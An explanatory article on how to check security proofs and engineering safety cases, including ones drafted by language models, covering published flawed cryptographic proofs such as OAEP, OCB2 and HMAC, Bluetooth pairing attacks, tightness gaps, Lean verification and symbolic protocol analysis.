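# Checking AI-Generated Security and Safety Arguments Before Relying on Them

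## What a security or safety argument claims, and what has to be checked

A security argument is reasoning that a system resists a stated attacker under stated assumptions. Cryptographers, who design methods for keeping messages secret and unaltered, often present such an argument as a theorem and call it a security proof. Engineers of nuclear plants and aircraft write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Nobody can test a payment system against every attack or a reactor against every accident, so the decision to rely on such a system depends partly on how good the argument is.

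Language models now draft both security and safety arguments. Readers have to check mostly the same things in these drafts as they did before models wrote them, so we explain the arguments themselves first.

### Two devices agree on a key

Suppose a phone and a laptop need a secret key to encrypt what they send each other by radio. They can agree on one by following a protocol, a fixed set of rules for the messages they exchange. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) describes a simplified version of the protocol that Bluetooth, the short-range radio standard, has for this purpose. Both devices start from the same public point P on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve whose points can be added together. The phone picks a secret random number a and sends A = aP, which is P added to itself a times. The laptop picks its own secret random number b and sends B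 = bP. The phone then computes aB and the laptop computes bA. Both get the same point, abP, and its first coordinate is the key.

Whether this is secure depends on the attacker. An adversary model states what the attacker can see, do and compute, and what counts as success. The first attacker to consider is an eavesdropper who sees P, A and B, has a realistic amount of computing time, and succeeds by producing the key. Nobody has proved outright that this eavesdropper must fail, but cryptographers offer a reduction, which is a proof that anyone who breaks the system could also solve a problem believed to be hard. The hard problem here is to find abP when given only P, aP and bP. Someone who wants to solve it gives the three points to the eavesdropper as if they were recorded radio traffic. A successful eavesdropper returns the first coordinate of abP, which narrows the answer to at most two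 points on the curve. A working attack would therefore provide a working method for the hard problem. The argument assumes that no such method exists, so it is only as strong as the grounds for believing that assumption.

The reduction is this short because the assumption nearly restates the claim. It is correct, but it covers only an attacker who reads messages without altering them. An attacker who can alter messages can sit between the devices, run one exchange with the phone and another with the laptop, and end up sharing a key with each.

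Bluetooth deals with the stronger attacker in a second phase. The devices exchange fresh random numbers, and each device hashes these together with the first coordinates of A and B to get a six-digit number. (A hash function turns any input into a short, scrambled digest.) The owner then checks that the two displays match. If the attacker has changed any input to the hash, the displays will still match by chance about one time in a million. The security claim now includes that probability, and it also depends on the owner actually comparing the digits.

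### The five parts of a security argument

Koblitz and Menezes list four components of a security proof: the protocol description, the definitions, the assumptions and the proof itself. They add that there should ideally be a fifth, an interpretation of what the theorem guarantees to the people who will use the system. Any one of the five can be flawed even if the others are sound.

A reviewer checks whether the protocol description matches what the devices will do, including the choice of parameters, the generation of keys and every verification step. A phrase like "the laptop sends a point on the curve" leaves out a necessary check, because a dishonest laptop can send a point from some other curve, and a phone that does not check may reveal its secret. The proof then tends to have the same gap, because its writer assumes that any point received is on the right curve. Lindell's 2009 security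 proof for this Bluetooth mode covered a slightly different protocol from the one in the devices, and nine years later Biham and Neumann published an attack that exploited the difference.

The definitions specify the adversary's goal, its means of interacting with the protocol and its computing power. A typical goal is to tell which of two messages someone has encrypted, within time t and after q queries to honest users, with probability at least ½ + ε. Guessing is right half the time, so ε measures the attacker's advantage over guessing. The reviewer wants to know what a real attacker could do that the definition leaves out. Real attackers time a device's responses, measure its power consumption and study its error messages. They look for whatever the model omits because, as Koblitz and Menezes remark, cryptography deals with clever and malicious people, whereas most applied mathematics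 deals with natural phenomena.

Assumptions vary in quality. Many people have tried, without success, to refute the assumption that factoring large integers is hard. Another common assumption is that a hash function behaves like an ideal random function, which no actual program does exactly. The reviewer asks what evidence supports each assumption and who has tried to break it. An assumption introduced for the paper at hand deserves less credit than one that has survived decades of attack.

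A reviewer has to check that every step of the proof follows, and also how much more work the reduction takes than the attack it starts from. Suppose the hard problem takes 2^128 steps to solve, and the reduction turns any attack into a solution that takes 2^40 times as many steps as the attack. The theorem then rules out only attacks of fewer than 2^88 steps. Cryptographers call the extra factor of 2^40 a tightness gap, and if the gap is large enough, a correct proof gives no useful guarantee at the key sizes people use.

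The last thing to check is the interpretation, meaning whether the assurance that users receive matches the theorem. Koblitz and Menezes prefer the word "argument" to "proof", because most people think a proved theorem should be accepted without questioning or reading it. They think certainty about communications security is unattainable. They still value proofs, because writing one requires precision, a proof rules out categories of attack so that testing can concentrate on others, and a failed attempt at a reduction sometimes points to a real weakness in the protocol.

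### How a safety case differs from a theorem

The safety case comes from engineering. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced it in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and the AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, describe an assurance case as a tree with the main claim at the top, subclaims branching out below it, and evidence at the leaves. The steps between claims are inferences. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024), following the international standard ISO/IEC 15026, defines an inference as a reasoning step that derives a claim from a list of subclaims in a specified context.

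In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, three subclaims support the claim that a test process is sound: the means of judging whether a test passed is sound, the test procedure is sound, and the software under test is the software that will actually run. If something else could spoil the tests, the step from subclaims to claim is inductive, meaning that the subclaims strongly support the claim without ensuring it. To make the step deductive, the writer has to add a side condition that nothing else could spoil the tests, and find evidence for it too.

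Evidence needs its own scrutiny. In the same example, engineers have validated the means of judging tests extensively, but against the previous version of the system. Where the requirements have since changed, the old results would look the same whether the method is sound or not. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend thinking about the weight of evidence e for a claim c with a measure due to Kemeny and Oppenheim:

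(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. When the evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, the measure is zero, regardless of the report's length. The outdated validation is a defeater, which is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence in a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to look for defeaters and record in the case how they dealt with each one.

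A theorem follows with certainty from its premises, but the premises of a safety case are only "reasonable or plausible", in Bloomfield and Rushby's words, and so is its conclusion. If every inference is deductive and the claims at the leaves are independent, confidence in the top claim is the product of the confidence in each leaf claim. Twenty claims held at 99 percent then give about 82 percent at the top, and twenty held at 95 percent give about 36 percent. A long case can therefore be weak even if each claim is convincing on its own. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against attaching real numbers, though, and cite a review by Graydon and Holloway in which all twelve published methods for quantifying confidence could produce implausible results.

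A proved theorem stays proved, but Feakins and colleagues insist that a safety case should accompany a system from early development to decommissioning and change with it.

Like safety cases, security proofs depend on evidence and judgement. The proof itself is deductive, but deduction cannot settle whether the description matches the device, whether the adversary model matches real attackers, or whether the problem assumed to be hard is actually hard.

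### What a verifier does

A verifier is a program that checks or searches for a proof of a formal statement, which is a statement written in a language with exact rules of meaning. Some verifiers do much of the searching themselves. They take a computer program and a specification, which precisely states the property to be proved, and generate proof obligations, the formal statements that must hold for the program to count as verified. A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, checks proofs that a person or a model has written step by step in a formal language. Both kinds of verifier check a proof against a formal statement, but they cannot check whether the statement matches what its author meant.

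A proof assistant accepts a proof only if it passes the kernel, a small core that does nothing except check finished proofs. According to Lean's documentation, the helper programs that build proofs can contain bugs without endangering the result, since the kernel checks whatever they produce. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, concludes that writing formal proofs is among the best uses of language models, because although a model may invent nonsense, the checker will reject an invalid proof and make the model try again.

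That is a strong point about proofs, but it does not apply to statements. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, shows a two-line formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed. This mistake would be noticed because no proof of the statement could pass. A statement that is true but weaker than intended can be proved, so the proof check would not reveal the mistake. If the specification for the pairing protocol describes an attacker who only listens, the kernel can accept a correct proof while the phone's owner still has no protection against an attacker who alters messages.

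A formal statement is faithful if it means the same thing as the claim it is supposed to represent. Faithfulness matters even more in autoformalization, where an AI system translates ordinary mathematical text into a formal language. The university lecture *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* warns that a green checkmark at this step "can still certify the wrong theorem".

The trusted base is everything that the check does not establish but that must be correct for a checked result to mean what its author claims. It includes faithfulness, the soundness of the verifier's logic, and the kernel. A kernel is small but can still be wrong, and Xena mentions a soundness bug in Lean. For a proof about a program, the trusted base may also include the compiler that turns the source text into what the machine runs. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates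 whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. Its strictest procedure builds the proof in isolation and can run a second, independent checker on it, but the result still depends on someone having written the right statement.

### Models as authors

The US Department of Energy (2026) announced in March that an AI tool from the company Everstar had turned a preliminary safety analysis for a gas-cooled reactor into 208 pages of licensing material in one day, a task that usually takes a team four to six weeks. The department praised the draft's "quality, rigor, and depth". Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports a less enthusiastic account from a department spokesperson, who said the expert reviewer found the result consistent with a "Revision 0 document", or first draft, and that the tool had some trouble distinguishing a parameter's safety limits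 from its operating range. This confusion is serious in a safety case because a plant normally runs within the operating range and must not cross the safety limit. Experts had also written the source documents and the instructions that steered the tool, so the demonstration mainly involved converting existing material.

Anthropic reports that its Claude agents produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, during which people wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal. The code came to 13 million lines, according to Xena. Nobody is going to read all of it, but Lean's kernel checks the proof, and people can easily read the one-line statement. Security claims seldom fit on one line because they have to include the protocol and the adversary model. Researchers are working on them nonetheless. *CrypFormBench* (2026) measures how well language models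 carry out formal analysis of cryptographic schemes, and *ShannonProver* (2026) aims to automate formal cryptographic proofs.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large release of results from an internal model. By Xena's count, it held 722 papers, around 45 percent of them with some Lean code. A reader of such a release might rely on three different things. The first is the conclusion that the theorem is true or the protocol is secure. The second is the written reasoning, which a person can follow and question. The third is the formal proof, which a verifier can check without anyone having read the paper.

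Any of these can hold when another fails. A sign error has led to the retraction of three of the OpenAI papers, none of which had Lean code, but a faulty proof can still have a true conclusion. A formal proof can be valid while the prose beside it contains mistakes, because the kernel doesn't check the prose. A paper can also be correct while its Lean code covers only an intermediate result, as with some of the papers in the release.

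Which of the three matters depends on the decision. Someone choosing a phone needs only the conclusion, and has to take it on somebody's authority. An engineer who wants to drop a check from the pairing protocol needs the reasoning, to find out what the check was for. A reviewer with a formal proof can rely on the kernel to check the individual steps, but must still read the specification and decide whether to trust the rest of the trusted base. The reactor draft had no formal proof. The tool's instructions included self-check and quality assurance routines, after which an expert had to read and judge the draft.

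## Where published security proofs have gone wrong

When no program can check a security argument, the decision to rely on it depends on expert review. Cryptographers have reviewed one another's proofs since the 1990s and have repeatedly accepted incorrect ones, including some for schemes that standards bodies later adopted. In most of the cases below, the proof depended on a condition that nobody had checked.

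### Ten flawed proofs

Koblitz and Menezes collected ten major security claims whose proofs contained fallacies. All ten concern schemes that have, or once had, practical importance.

| Subject of the proof | Proof published | Error reported | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAEP, padding for public-key encryption | Eurocrypt 1994 | 2002 | 8 |
| Digital signature schemes | Eurocrypt 2002 | 2012 | 10 |
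| Identity-based encryption, where a name serves as the public key | SIAM Journal on Computing 2003 | 2005 | 2 |
| GCM, authenticated encryption | Indocrypt 2004 | 2012 | 8 |
| HMQV, key agreement | Crypto 2005 | 2007 | 2 |
| CBC-MAC and EMAC, message authentication | Crypto 2005 and ICALP 2006 | 2016 | 11 and 10 |
| Triple encryption | Eurocrypt 2006 | 2009 | 3 |
| XLS, symmetric encryption | FSE 2007 | 2014 | 7 |
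| XCB, tweakable encryption | SAC 2007 | 2015 | 8 |
| Building an ideal cipher from a random function | Crypto 2008 | 2011 | 3 |

Five of the ten errors were not reported in print for eight years or more. Some of the delays were a little shorter than they appear in the table, which gives the dates of journal versions. Victor Shoup first circulated his criticism of OAEP in 2000, and Bernstein, in *The impact of security proofs*, dates the XCB correction to 2013. Koblitz and Menezes say that seven of the ten proofs appeared in papers from Crypto and Eurocrypt, the field's most prestigious conferences. The table shows only six because it lists the identity-based encryption paper by its journal version.

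These figures don't give an error rate, because Koblitz and Menezes chose notable failures and nobody has counted the correct proofs for comparable schemes. They also list several dozen more flawed proofs, again without a total number of proofs to compare them with. An error is listed only after someone has found it and written it up, so a proof that nobody rereads looks sound, and people have had little time to find errors in recent ones. The large share from Crypto and Eurocrypt may only mean that people reread papers from those conferences more often. The table does show that a serious error can survive acceptance at a leading conference and years of use.

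### Bluetooth: a proof about a slightly different protocol

In Bluetooth's numeric comparison mode, two devices exchange points on an elliptic curve, and their owner compares six digits on the two displays. *Comparison-Based Key Exchange and the Security of the Numeric Comparison Mode* (Lindell, 2009) gives a rigorous proof that this mode is secure. The proof treats the curve as an abstract group, meaning a set whose elements combine by a fixed rule and have no other structure. These elements have no coordinates, so in the paper's version of the protocol each device hashes both exchanged elements whole to get the six digits. Real devices hash only the first coordinate of each point, and the real protocol does not authenticate the second.

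Biham and Neumann, in *Breaking the Bluetooth Pairing*, exploited this difference in 2018. An attacker between the devices can change only the second coordinates without affecting what either device displays. The altered points no longer lie on the right curve, and a device that fails to check for this may compute a key that the attacker can predict. The simpler form of the attack succeeded in 25 percent of pairings, and the form in which the attacker stayed active throughout succeeded in 50 percent. Bluetooth's designers had aimed for a success rate of one in a million. Koblitz and Menezes point out that in Lindell's version of the protocol, the two displays would almost certainly have differed, revealing the attack.

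The Bluetooth standard listed checking that a point lies on the curve as one of three optional defences against an older attack. Most manufacturers instead changed their devices' private keys from time to time, and none of the implementations that Biham and Neumann tested made the check. A reviewer could have found the discrepancy without advanced mathematics by comparing the hash inputs in Lindell's paper with those in the specification.

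Even a proof with the right hash inputs would have covered only one of Bluetooth's several pairing modes, which suit devices with different buttons and displays. Fischlin and Sanina note in *Cryptographic Analysis of the Bluetooth Secure Connection Protocol Suite* that earlier analyses, including Lindell's, often considered a single mode in isolation.

HMQV, the key agreement protocol in the table, shows how a proof can lead a designer to remove a useful check. In its predecessor, MQV, each party validated the other's public key. Hugo Krawczyk dropped this step to make the protocol faster, because his proof seemed to work without it. According to Koblitz and Menezes, the step was there to prevent a known attack, Krawczyk's proof had flaws, and some versions of HMQV were vulnerable to that attack.

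### Definitions and assumptions

A proof can also cover a weaker attacker than the security definition describes. Stern's *Why Provable Security Matters?* gives the example of ESIGN, a fast digital signature scheme that its designers submitted for standardization with a security proof. The usual definition lets an attacker request signatures on any messages, including the same message several times, before trying to forge a signature on a new one. ESIGN uses fresh random numbers, so a repeated request produces a different signature, but the proof held only for attackers who never repeat a request. No attack followed, and a simple change to the scheme restored the full claim. The proof also needed a condition on one of ESIGN's parameters that excluded some of the fastest choices, and Okamoto and Stern needed analytic number theory to remove that condition.

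Koblitz and Menezes describe a similar oversight with a worse result. The proof for a method of checking many RSA signatures at once assumed that all the messages in a batch were different. The security definition did not require this, and an attacker could use repeated messages to slip an unsigned one into the batch. Only this second oversight allowed forgeries, so a reviewer who finds a small gap can't assume that its consequences are small. Definitions can also go out of date, as with the Needham–Schroeder protocol, whose designers assumed in the 1970s that every participant would follow the rules.

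Assumptions can be wrong even when authors state them openly. In 2001 Claus Schnorr observed that his blind signature scheme, in which a person signs a message without seeing it, would be secure under many simultaneous signing sessions only if a problem about systems of equations was hard to solve. This told readers which assumption to check. Twenty years later Benhamouda and colleagues found a fast algorithm for the problem, which showed that the scheme is insecure in that setting.

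The security proof for XMSS-T, another signature scheme, relied on an assumption that was almost certainly false from the start. The proof required a function in which every output comes from at least two inputs, and the scheme's designers wrote that a random function could be expected to qualify. Chris Peikert pointed out that in a random function about 37 percent of the possible outputs come from exactly one input. The proof could be patched, but the resulting guarantee was weaker by a factor of around 2^60. SPHINCS+, at the time a candidate for a US standard, had already built on XMSS-T, so its security theorem overstated its guarantee until its designers corrected it.

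### OAEP: a step that nobody had proved

RSA on its own always turns the same message into the same ciphertext, so practical systems first mix the message with random bits. In 1994 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway proposed OAEP, which does this with two hash functions. They meant it to work with RSA or any other trapdoor permutation, a function that anyone can compute but only the holder of a secret can reverse. OAEP became the industry standard for RSA encryption.

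Users wanted resistance to adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack. In this attack, the attacker picks two messages, receives an encryption of one of them as a target, and tries to tell which it is. Before and after receiving the target, the attacker may have any other ciphertext decrypted. A proof has to show that these decryptions don't help the attacker tell which message was encrypted.

Bellare and Rogaway's argument uses a simulator, a program that answers decryption requests without the private key. The argument treats the hash functions as ideal random functions whose values can be learned only by querying them. Anyone who constructs a valid ciphertext must then have made certain queries, so the simulator can find the message by searching a list of the queries. If a program can answer the requests without the private key, the answers seem to give the attacker nothing new.

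In *OAEP Reconsidered*, Shoup found that this reasoning fails once the attacker has the target. Whoever encrypted the target also queried the hash functions, and the attacker hasn't seen those queries. If the attacker submits a ciphertext related to the target, the simulator may need a value from one of the unseen queries to answer correctly. But if the simulator has the values behind the target, it already has what the reduction was supposed to extract from the attacker, so the proof fails. The argument works only for attackers who stop asking for decryptions before the target arrives, a limited threat called a lunchtime attack.

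Shoup also traced how the field came to believe that a complete proof existed. The 1994 paper proved that OAEP has a property it called plaintext awareness. A 1998 paper gave the same name to a new property and correctly proved that this one implies full security. It also described OAEP as plaintext aware, without making clear in which sense. A reader who followed only the names would have thought the proof was complete, but no one had proved that OAEP had the new property or that the old one implied full security.

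Shoup then proved that no standard reduction, one that treats the permutation and the attacker as black boxes, could close the gap for OAEP in general. This was not an attack on RSA-OAEP. Shoup sketched a separate proof for RSA with exponent 3, and Fujisaki, Okamoto, Pointcheval and Stern extended the result to every exponent. RSA-OAEP had been secure, in Shoup's words, "essentially by accident, rather than by design", since both proofs use algebraic properties of RSA that had no role in the original argument.

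Stern, who co-wrote the replacement proof, argues that the original was not incorrect, because Bellare and Rogaway never claimed resistance to the adaptive attack. Shoup thinks they claimed chosen-ciphertext security without proving it and left unclear which kind they meant. Under either reading of the 1994 paper, people who adopted OAEP because they believed it was proven to resist adaptive attacks were mistaken, since no such proof existed.

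### OCB2: a rule that the proof broke

Authenticated encryption keeps a message secret and lets the receiver detect any change to it. In 2004 Rogaway published an efficient authenticated encryption scheme, OCB2, with a security proof, and it entered an ISO standard in 2009. OCB2 has an internal component that runs in two modes and is safe only if it never runs in both on the same input. Rogaway stated this rule in his paper, but his proof did not account for the fact that a receiver can break the rule by decrypting a suitably forged message.

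Inoue and Minematsu (2018), in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, showed that an attacker could create forgeries after seeing a single encryption of a mostly known message. They had been rereading OCB2's security proofs to learn from them and look for improvements when they noticed a small flaw. They first tried to repair it, because they strongly believed the design was secure. Their report said the attacks did not affect confidentiality. Two weeks after it appeared, Bertram Poettering showed that confidentiality failed too, and three days later Tetsu Iwata announced a way to recover whole messages.

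*Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) combined the three reports and proposed repairs with proofs. One repair adds only one operation per message, but devices that use it can't communicate with devices running the old version. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 (2019), the committee responsible for the standard, announced in January that nobody should still use OCB2 and that it was being removed from the standard.

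The attacks do not apply to the scheme's predecessor, OCB1, or its successor, OCB3. However, *A weakness in OCB3 used with short nonces* reports a small flaw in the OCB3 proof. The proof relies on an unstated condition on the nonce, a number that accompanies each message and should never repeat. Users who choose short nonces can lose both secrecy and authenticity until they change the key, even if they never repeat a nonce.

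### HMAC: a correct theorem and a wrong number

A message authentication code is a short tag computed from a message and a secret key, which lets a receiver with the same key detect changes. HMAC, a popular code, builds the tag from an ordinary hash function. The dispute over HMAC concerns a close relative, NMAC. Both cut the message into r blocks and feed them one at a time into a compression function f, which combines the current c-bit value with the next block to give a new c-bit value. The length c is 128 for the hash function MD5 and 160 for SHA-1.

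Bellare proved in 2006 that if f with a secret key is practically indistinguishable from a random function, then so is NMAC. An earlier proof had also assumed that nobody could find two messages with the same hash, which had turned out to be false for some real hash functions, so the new theorem was an advance. To explain its practical meaning, Bellare took guessing the key as the best general attack on f and concluded that NMAC was secure up to roughly this many queries:

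2^(c/2) / r

For messages of r = 2^20 blocks, the bound for MD5 is 2^64 / 2^20 = 2^44, or about 17.6 trillion queries. For SHA-1 it is 2^80 / 2^20 = 2^60.

Koblitz and Menezes found a flaw in this interpretation in 2012. Bellare's reduction turns an attack on NMAC into an attack on f, but the attack on f needs a hint, a pair of messages that makes a certain probability as large as possible. Such a pair exists, but finding it is infeasible. Theorists describe algorithms that may use hints of this kind as non-uniform. For the theorem to guarantee anything, f has to resist non-uniform attacks as well, and key guessing is far from the best of these. In one simple attack, the hint is the message block for which the fifth output bit of f is most often 1 across all keys. An attacker who asks for the output on that block and looks at the fifth bit has a better chance of telling f from a random function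 than one who guesses keys. Bellare's calculation then guarantees security up to at most this many queries:

2^(c/4) / √r

This is the square root of the original figure. With the same message length, the bound for MD5 falls to 2^32 / 2^10 = 2^22, about 4.2 million queries, and the bound for SHA-1 falls to 2^30, about a billion. Koblitz and Menezes think this level of security has little practical value, and the true guarantee may be even lower, because better non-uniform attacks may exist for particular hash functions.

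Koblitz and Menezes did not break HMAC or refute the theorem. Bellare replied by email that his paper stated concrete bounds, that such a framework is "inherently non-uniform", and that he hadn't expected readers who were unfamiliar with this. Coretti and colleagues report that theorists largely agree with him that non-uniform attackers are the right model, even though it may include unrealistic attackers. Defenders of the model also say that ruling out more powerful attackers makes a theorem stronger. Koblitz and Menezes answer that it makes the assumption stronger too, since f must now resist attackers who are given hints they didn't have to compute. It is usually unclear how to test this assumption, because real attackers don't have such hints.

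Bellare's reply is a reasonable defence of the theorem, but it does not justify his figure of 2^44, which he got by applying a theorem about non-uniform attacks to an attack that uses no hint.

### Correct proofs with no practical guarantee

A correct reduction can still have a large tightness gap, the factor by which it multiplies the work of an attack. Suppose an attacker breaks the protocol in time T with probability ε, and the reduction then solves the hard problem in time T′ with probability ε′. The gap is

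(T′ / ε′) / (T / ε) = T′ε / (Tε′)

which compares the time per success for the hard problem with the time per success for the attack. If the gap is close to 1, breaking the protocol is about as hard as solving the problem. If it is larger than the number of steps that the problem takes, the theorem rules out only attacks of less than one step.

Koblitz and Menezes give an example from lattice-based cryptography, which many people favour for protection against quantum computers. Its supporters cite a theorem by Oded Regev that relates typical cases of one problem to the hardest cases of another. The theorem is asymptotic, meaning it describes what happens as the sizes involved grow without limit. When Koblitz, Menezes and two colleagues worked it out for certain reasonable sizes, they found a tightness gap of 2^504, so at those sizes the theorem is useful only if solving the second problem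 takes more than 2^504 steps. Peikert had written that such reductions give a "hard-and-fast guarantee", which the four consider misleading for readers interested in practical cryptography.

An older case is the Blum-Blum-Shub generator, which produces random-looking bits by repeatedly squaring a number modulo a large integer n. An asymptotic theorem shows that the number of bits one can safely take at each step grows like log log n. For a 768-bit n, log₂ log₂ n is a little over 9, and people concluded that taking 9 bits per step was safe. But the best concrete versions of the theorem give no useful guarantee for that choice. One calculation guarantees security only against attackers whose running time is below a huge negative number, and another only against attackers who run for a tiny fraction of one step.

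Neither example shows that the scheme is weak. A large gap can mean only that nobody has found a better proof, but it can also hide a real weakness. The designers of the signature scheme MQDSS had an asymptotic proof and acknowledged that it didn't establish security for particular parameter sizes. They chose the sizes by looking at the best known attacks on the underlying problem, aiming to make an attack take 2^128 operations. In 2019 Kales and Zaverucha showed how to forge a signature in 2^95 operations, about 8.6 billion times fewer, without contradicting the proof.

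A gap can also arise when a system has many users. Many proofs cover one user with one key, but a real attacker may only need to break into any one of n accounts. For some encryption schemes with single-user proofs, researchers have found attacks on n users that are n times faster than the best known attack on one. With a billion users, such an attack lowers the security level by about 30 bits.

### What happened to the flawed claims

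Koblitz and Menezes distinguish four possible outcomes when someone finds an error in a security proof.

Some flawed proofs have been repaired, sometimes with a small change to the protocol. Nandi and co-authors found an error in the proof for EMAC, but a corrected proof established the original claim. Bernstein found a flaw in a thirteen-year-old proof about Schnorr signatures with many users and showed that the result holds if the signer also hashes the public key. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, then required this step.

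In other cases, only a weaker claim has been proved. CBC-MAC has a new proof with looser bounds, and GCM, which the US standards agency NIST had adopted in 2007, has one with a lower security level. The replacement proof for RSA-OAEP covers only RSA instead of every trapdoor permutation. The last proof in the table claimed that six rounds of scrambling are enough to build an ideal cipher from a random function. The researchers who found the error proved a result for fourteen rounds, with a large tightness gap.

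Sometimes nobody can find a satisfactory proof, but a convincing informal argument suggests that the same attacks are still impossible. None of the cases described here ended this way.

The worst outcome is an attack that disproves the claim, as happened with OCB2. XLS also turned out to be completely insecure and was later withdrawn. According to Bernstein, the correction for XCB brought a much weaker bound for some message lengths and an efficient attack for others.

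Koblitz and Menezes advise people to assume the worst until they know which outcome applies. The flaw in OCB2 supports this advice, since it looked minor at first even to the people who found it.

### Why reviewers missed the errors

Cryptographers publish mainly at conferences with strict deadlines, so authors and reviewers both work in a hurry. The proofs usually go in an appendix, which reviewers are not expected to read. One paper on checking many signatures at once left out a security proof, with only the note "Details omitted due to page limits." Boyd and Pavlovski later broke the scheme by exploiting a condition that it failed to check. Reviewing also brings little recognition, and Koblitz and Menezes think most researchers would rather write their own papers than work through someone else's long reductions.

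There are also more papers to check. The field's main preprint server published fewer than four papers a week in 2002 and an average of 24 a week in 2018 (1,251 over the year). Bellare and Rogaway wrote that many proofs in cryptography had become "essentially unverifiable".

These explanations are plausible, but they come from experienced insiders, and nobody has tested them by comparing hurried reviews with careful ones. They also don't explain why errors survived for years after publication, when deadlines no longer mattered. Part of the reason may be that people are less likely to look for flaws in a scheme once it has a proof. Inoue and Minematsu wrote that people widely believed OCB2 to be secure because of its proofs. Finding errors also seems to depend heavily on a few people who choose to look. Koblitz and Menezes single out Mridul Nandi of the Indian Statistical Institute, who with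 various co-authors found fallacies in proofs for at least eight kinds of schemes.

### The dispute over what proofs are worth

Koblitz and Menezes write in their survey that history has proved Shoup wrong "again and again". Two decades earlier, Shoup had written that a security proof essentially rules out all shortcuts, including ones nobody has imagined, so an attacker can only try to solve the hard problem directly. Herley and van Oorschot add that a proof guarantees something only about a mathematical system, so we must always ask how much of the guarantee applies to the real one.

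Stern defends security proofs more modestly than Shoup does. He recalls that standards writers used to work by trial and error, with poor results. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke a widely used format for RSA encryption by studying a server's error messages, and a year later two groups broke an ISO signature standard. Stern concludes that designers now need security proofs, but that a proof needs time and public discussion before anyone relies on it. He thinks even twenty-five months is too short to design and validate a cryptographic algorithm.

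Much of the disagreement is about whether proofs supplement attempts to break a scheme or replace them. Bernstein asks whether the proofs for GCM and XCB encouraged standardization before anyone had tried thoroughly to break the schemes, and whether they deterred later attempts. He doesn't answer either question, and two cases would not be enough to settle them. OCB2 gives each side some support. Confidence in its proof may have helped a fatal flaw survive for fourteen years, but two people then found the flaw by rereading the proof, which contained both the rule and the step that broke it. If Rogaway had published only the scheme and a record of failed attacks, they would not have had that step to examine.

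Koblitz and Menezes do not oppose proofs, but they want cryptographers to describe their results more humbly and to keep relying on sound engineering and attempts to break schemes. Stern would probably accept most of that. He differs from them mainly over how much to trust a new proof before others have examined it, and the table gives good reason to trust it little at first.

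## Choosing a tool that can check a security claim

The error in OCB2 survived for fourteen years because people had to find it by rereading. A verifier can do part of that work if it suits the claim. Symbolic tools search for sequences of messages that break a protocol, computational tools check reductions and the probabilities in them, and program verifiers check code against a specification, so a positive result means something different for each kind of tool.

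### Needham–Schroeder and the missing name

Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder's public-key protocol, published in 1978, is meant to assure two parties, A and B, that they are talking to each other. Anyone can encrypt a message with A's public key, but only A has the secret key that decrypts it, and the same goes for B. Each party also picks a nonce, here a random number for use in a single run. Lowe's *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* covers the three central messages. It leaves out four others in which the parties fetch each other's public keys, so it assumes that they already have them.

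1. A sends B the nonce Na and the name A, encrypted for B.
2. B sends A the nonces Na and Nb, encrypted for A.
3. A sends B the nonce Nb, encrypted for B.

Only B can decrypt the first message, so when A gets Na back, A can seemingly conclude that B is there. Only A can decrypt the second message, so when B gets Nb back, B can seemingly conclude that A is there.

The protocol's flaw went undetected for 17 years. A published analysis in a formal logic had supported the protocol, but Lowe calls that proof incorrect. He used FDR, a model checker, which is a program that explores every state a small system can reach. FDR tests whether a specification allows every sequence of events that the described system can produce. Lowe's system included an intruder, M, who could intercept messages, replay them and make up new ones from any nonces he had learned. M was also an ordinary user with his own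 key, and honest parties might start a run with him.

The check passed for the property that A finishes a run with B only if B took part. It failed for the reverse property, that B finishes a run with A only if A started one with B. FDR returned a sequence of events in which A starts a run with M, who passes Na on to B under A's name. B encrypts its reply for A, so M cannot read it, but the reply has exactly the form that A expects from M. When M forwards it, A decrypts it and sends Nb back to M, who can then finish the run with B. B now believes it is talking to A, although A never contacted B.

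Lowe's repair adds B's name to the second message. A expects M's name in the reply, finds B's, and stops. FDR found no attack on the repaired protocol, but it searched only a system with one A and one B, each limited to one run. Lowe proved by hand that an attack on a system of any size would imply an attack on the small one, so the result for larger systems depends on both the search and the hand proof.

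The attack needs a dishonest participant, but the designers had assumed that every participant would be honest. FDR could find it only because Lowe had made the intruder one of the users, with its own key.

### Symbolic tools: every sequence of messages, perfect encryption

ProVerif and Tamarin, the symbolic tools that researchers have used most on large real protocols, can cover an unlimited number of runs without a separate hand proof. This matters because some protocols become insecure only above a certain number of simultaneous runs.

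The user supplies rules for what each participant sends and receives, a property to prove, and equations for the cryptography. Barbosa, Barthe and colleagues, in *SoK*, a survey of computer-aided cryptography, give the equation for encryption with a shared key:

Dec(Enc(m, k), k) = m

Encryption can be modeled by a single equation, under which decrypting with the key k gives back the message m. The attacker controls the network but can compute only what the equation allows. An attacker without the full key therefore learns nothing from the ciphertext, even if they know all but one bit of the key. In *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, Paulson (2022) defends this assumption of perfect encryption by arguing that no protocol could be secure without good encryption, and that the aim is to find attacks that bypass it.

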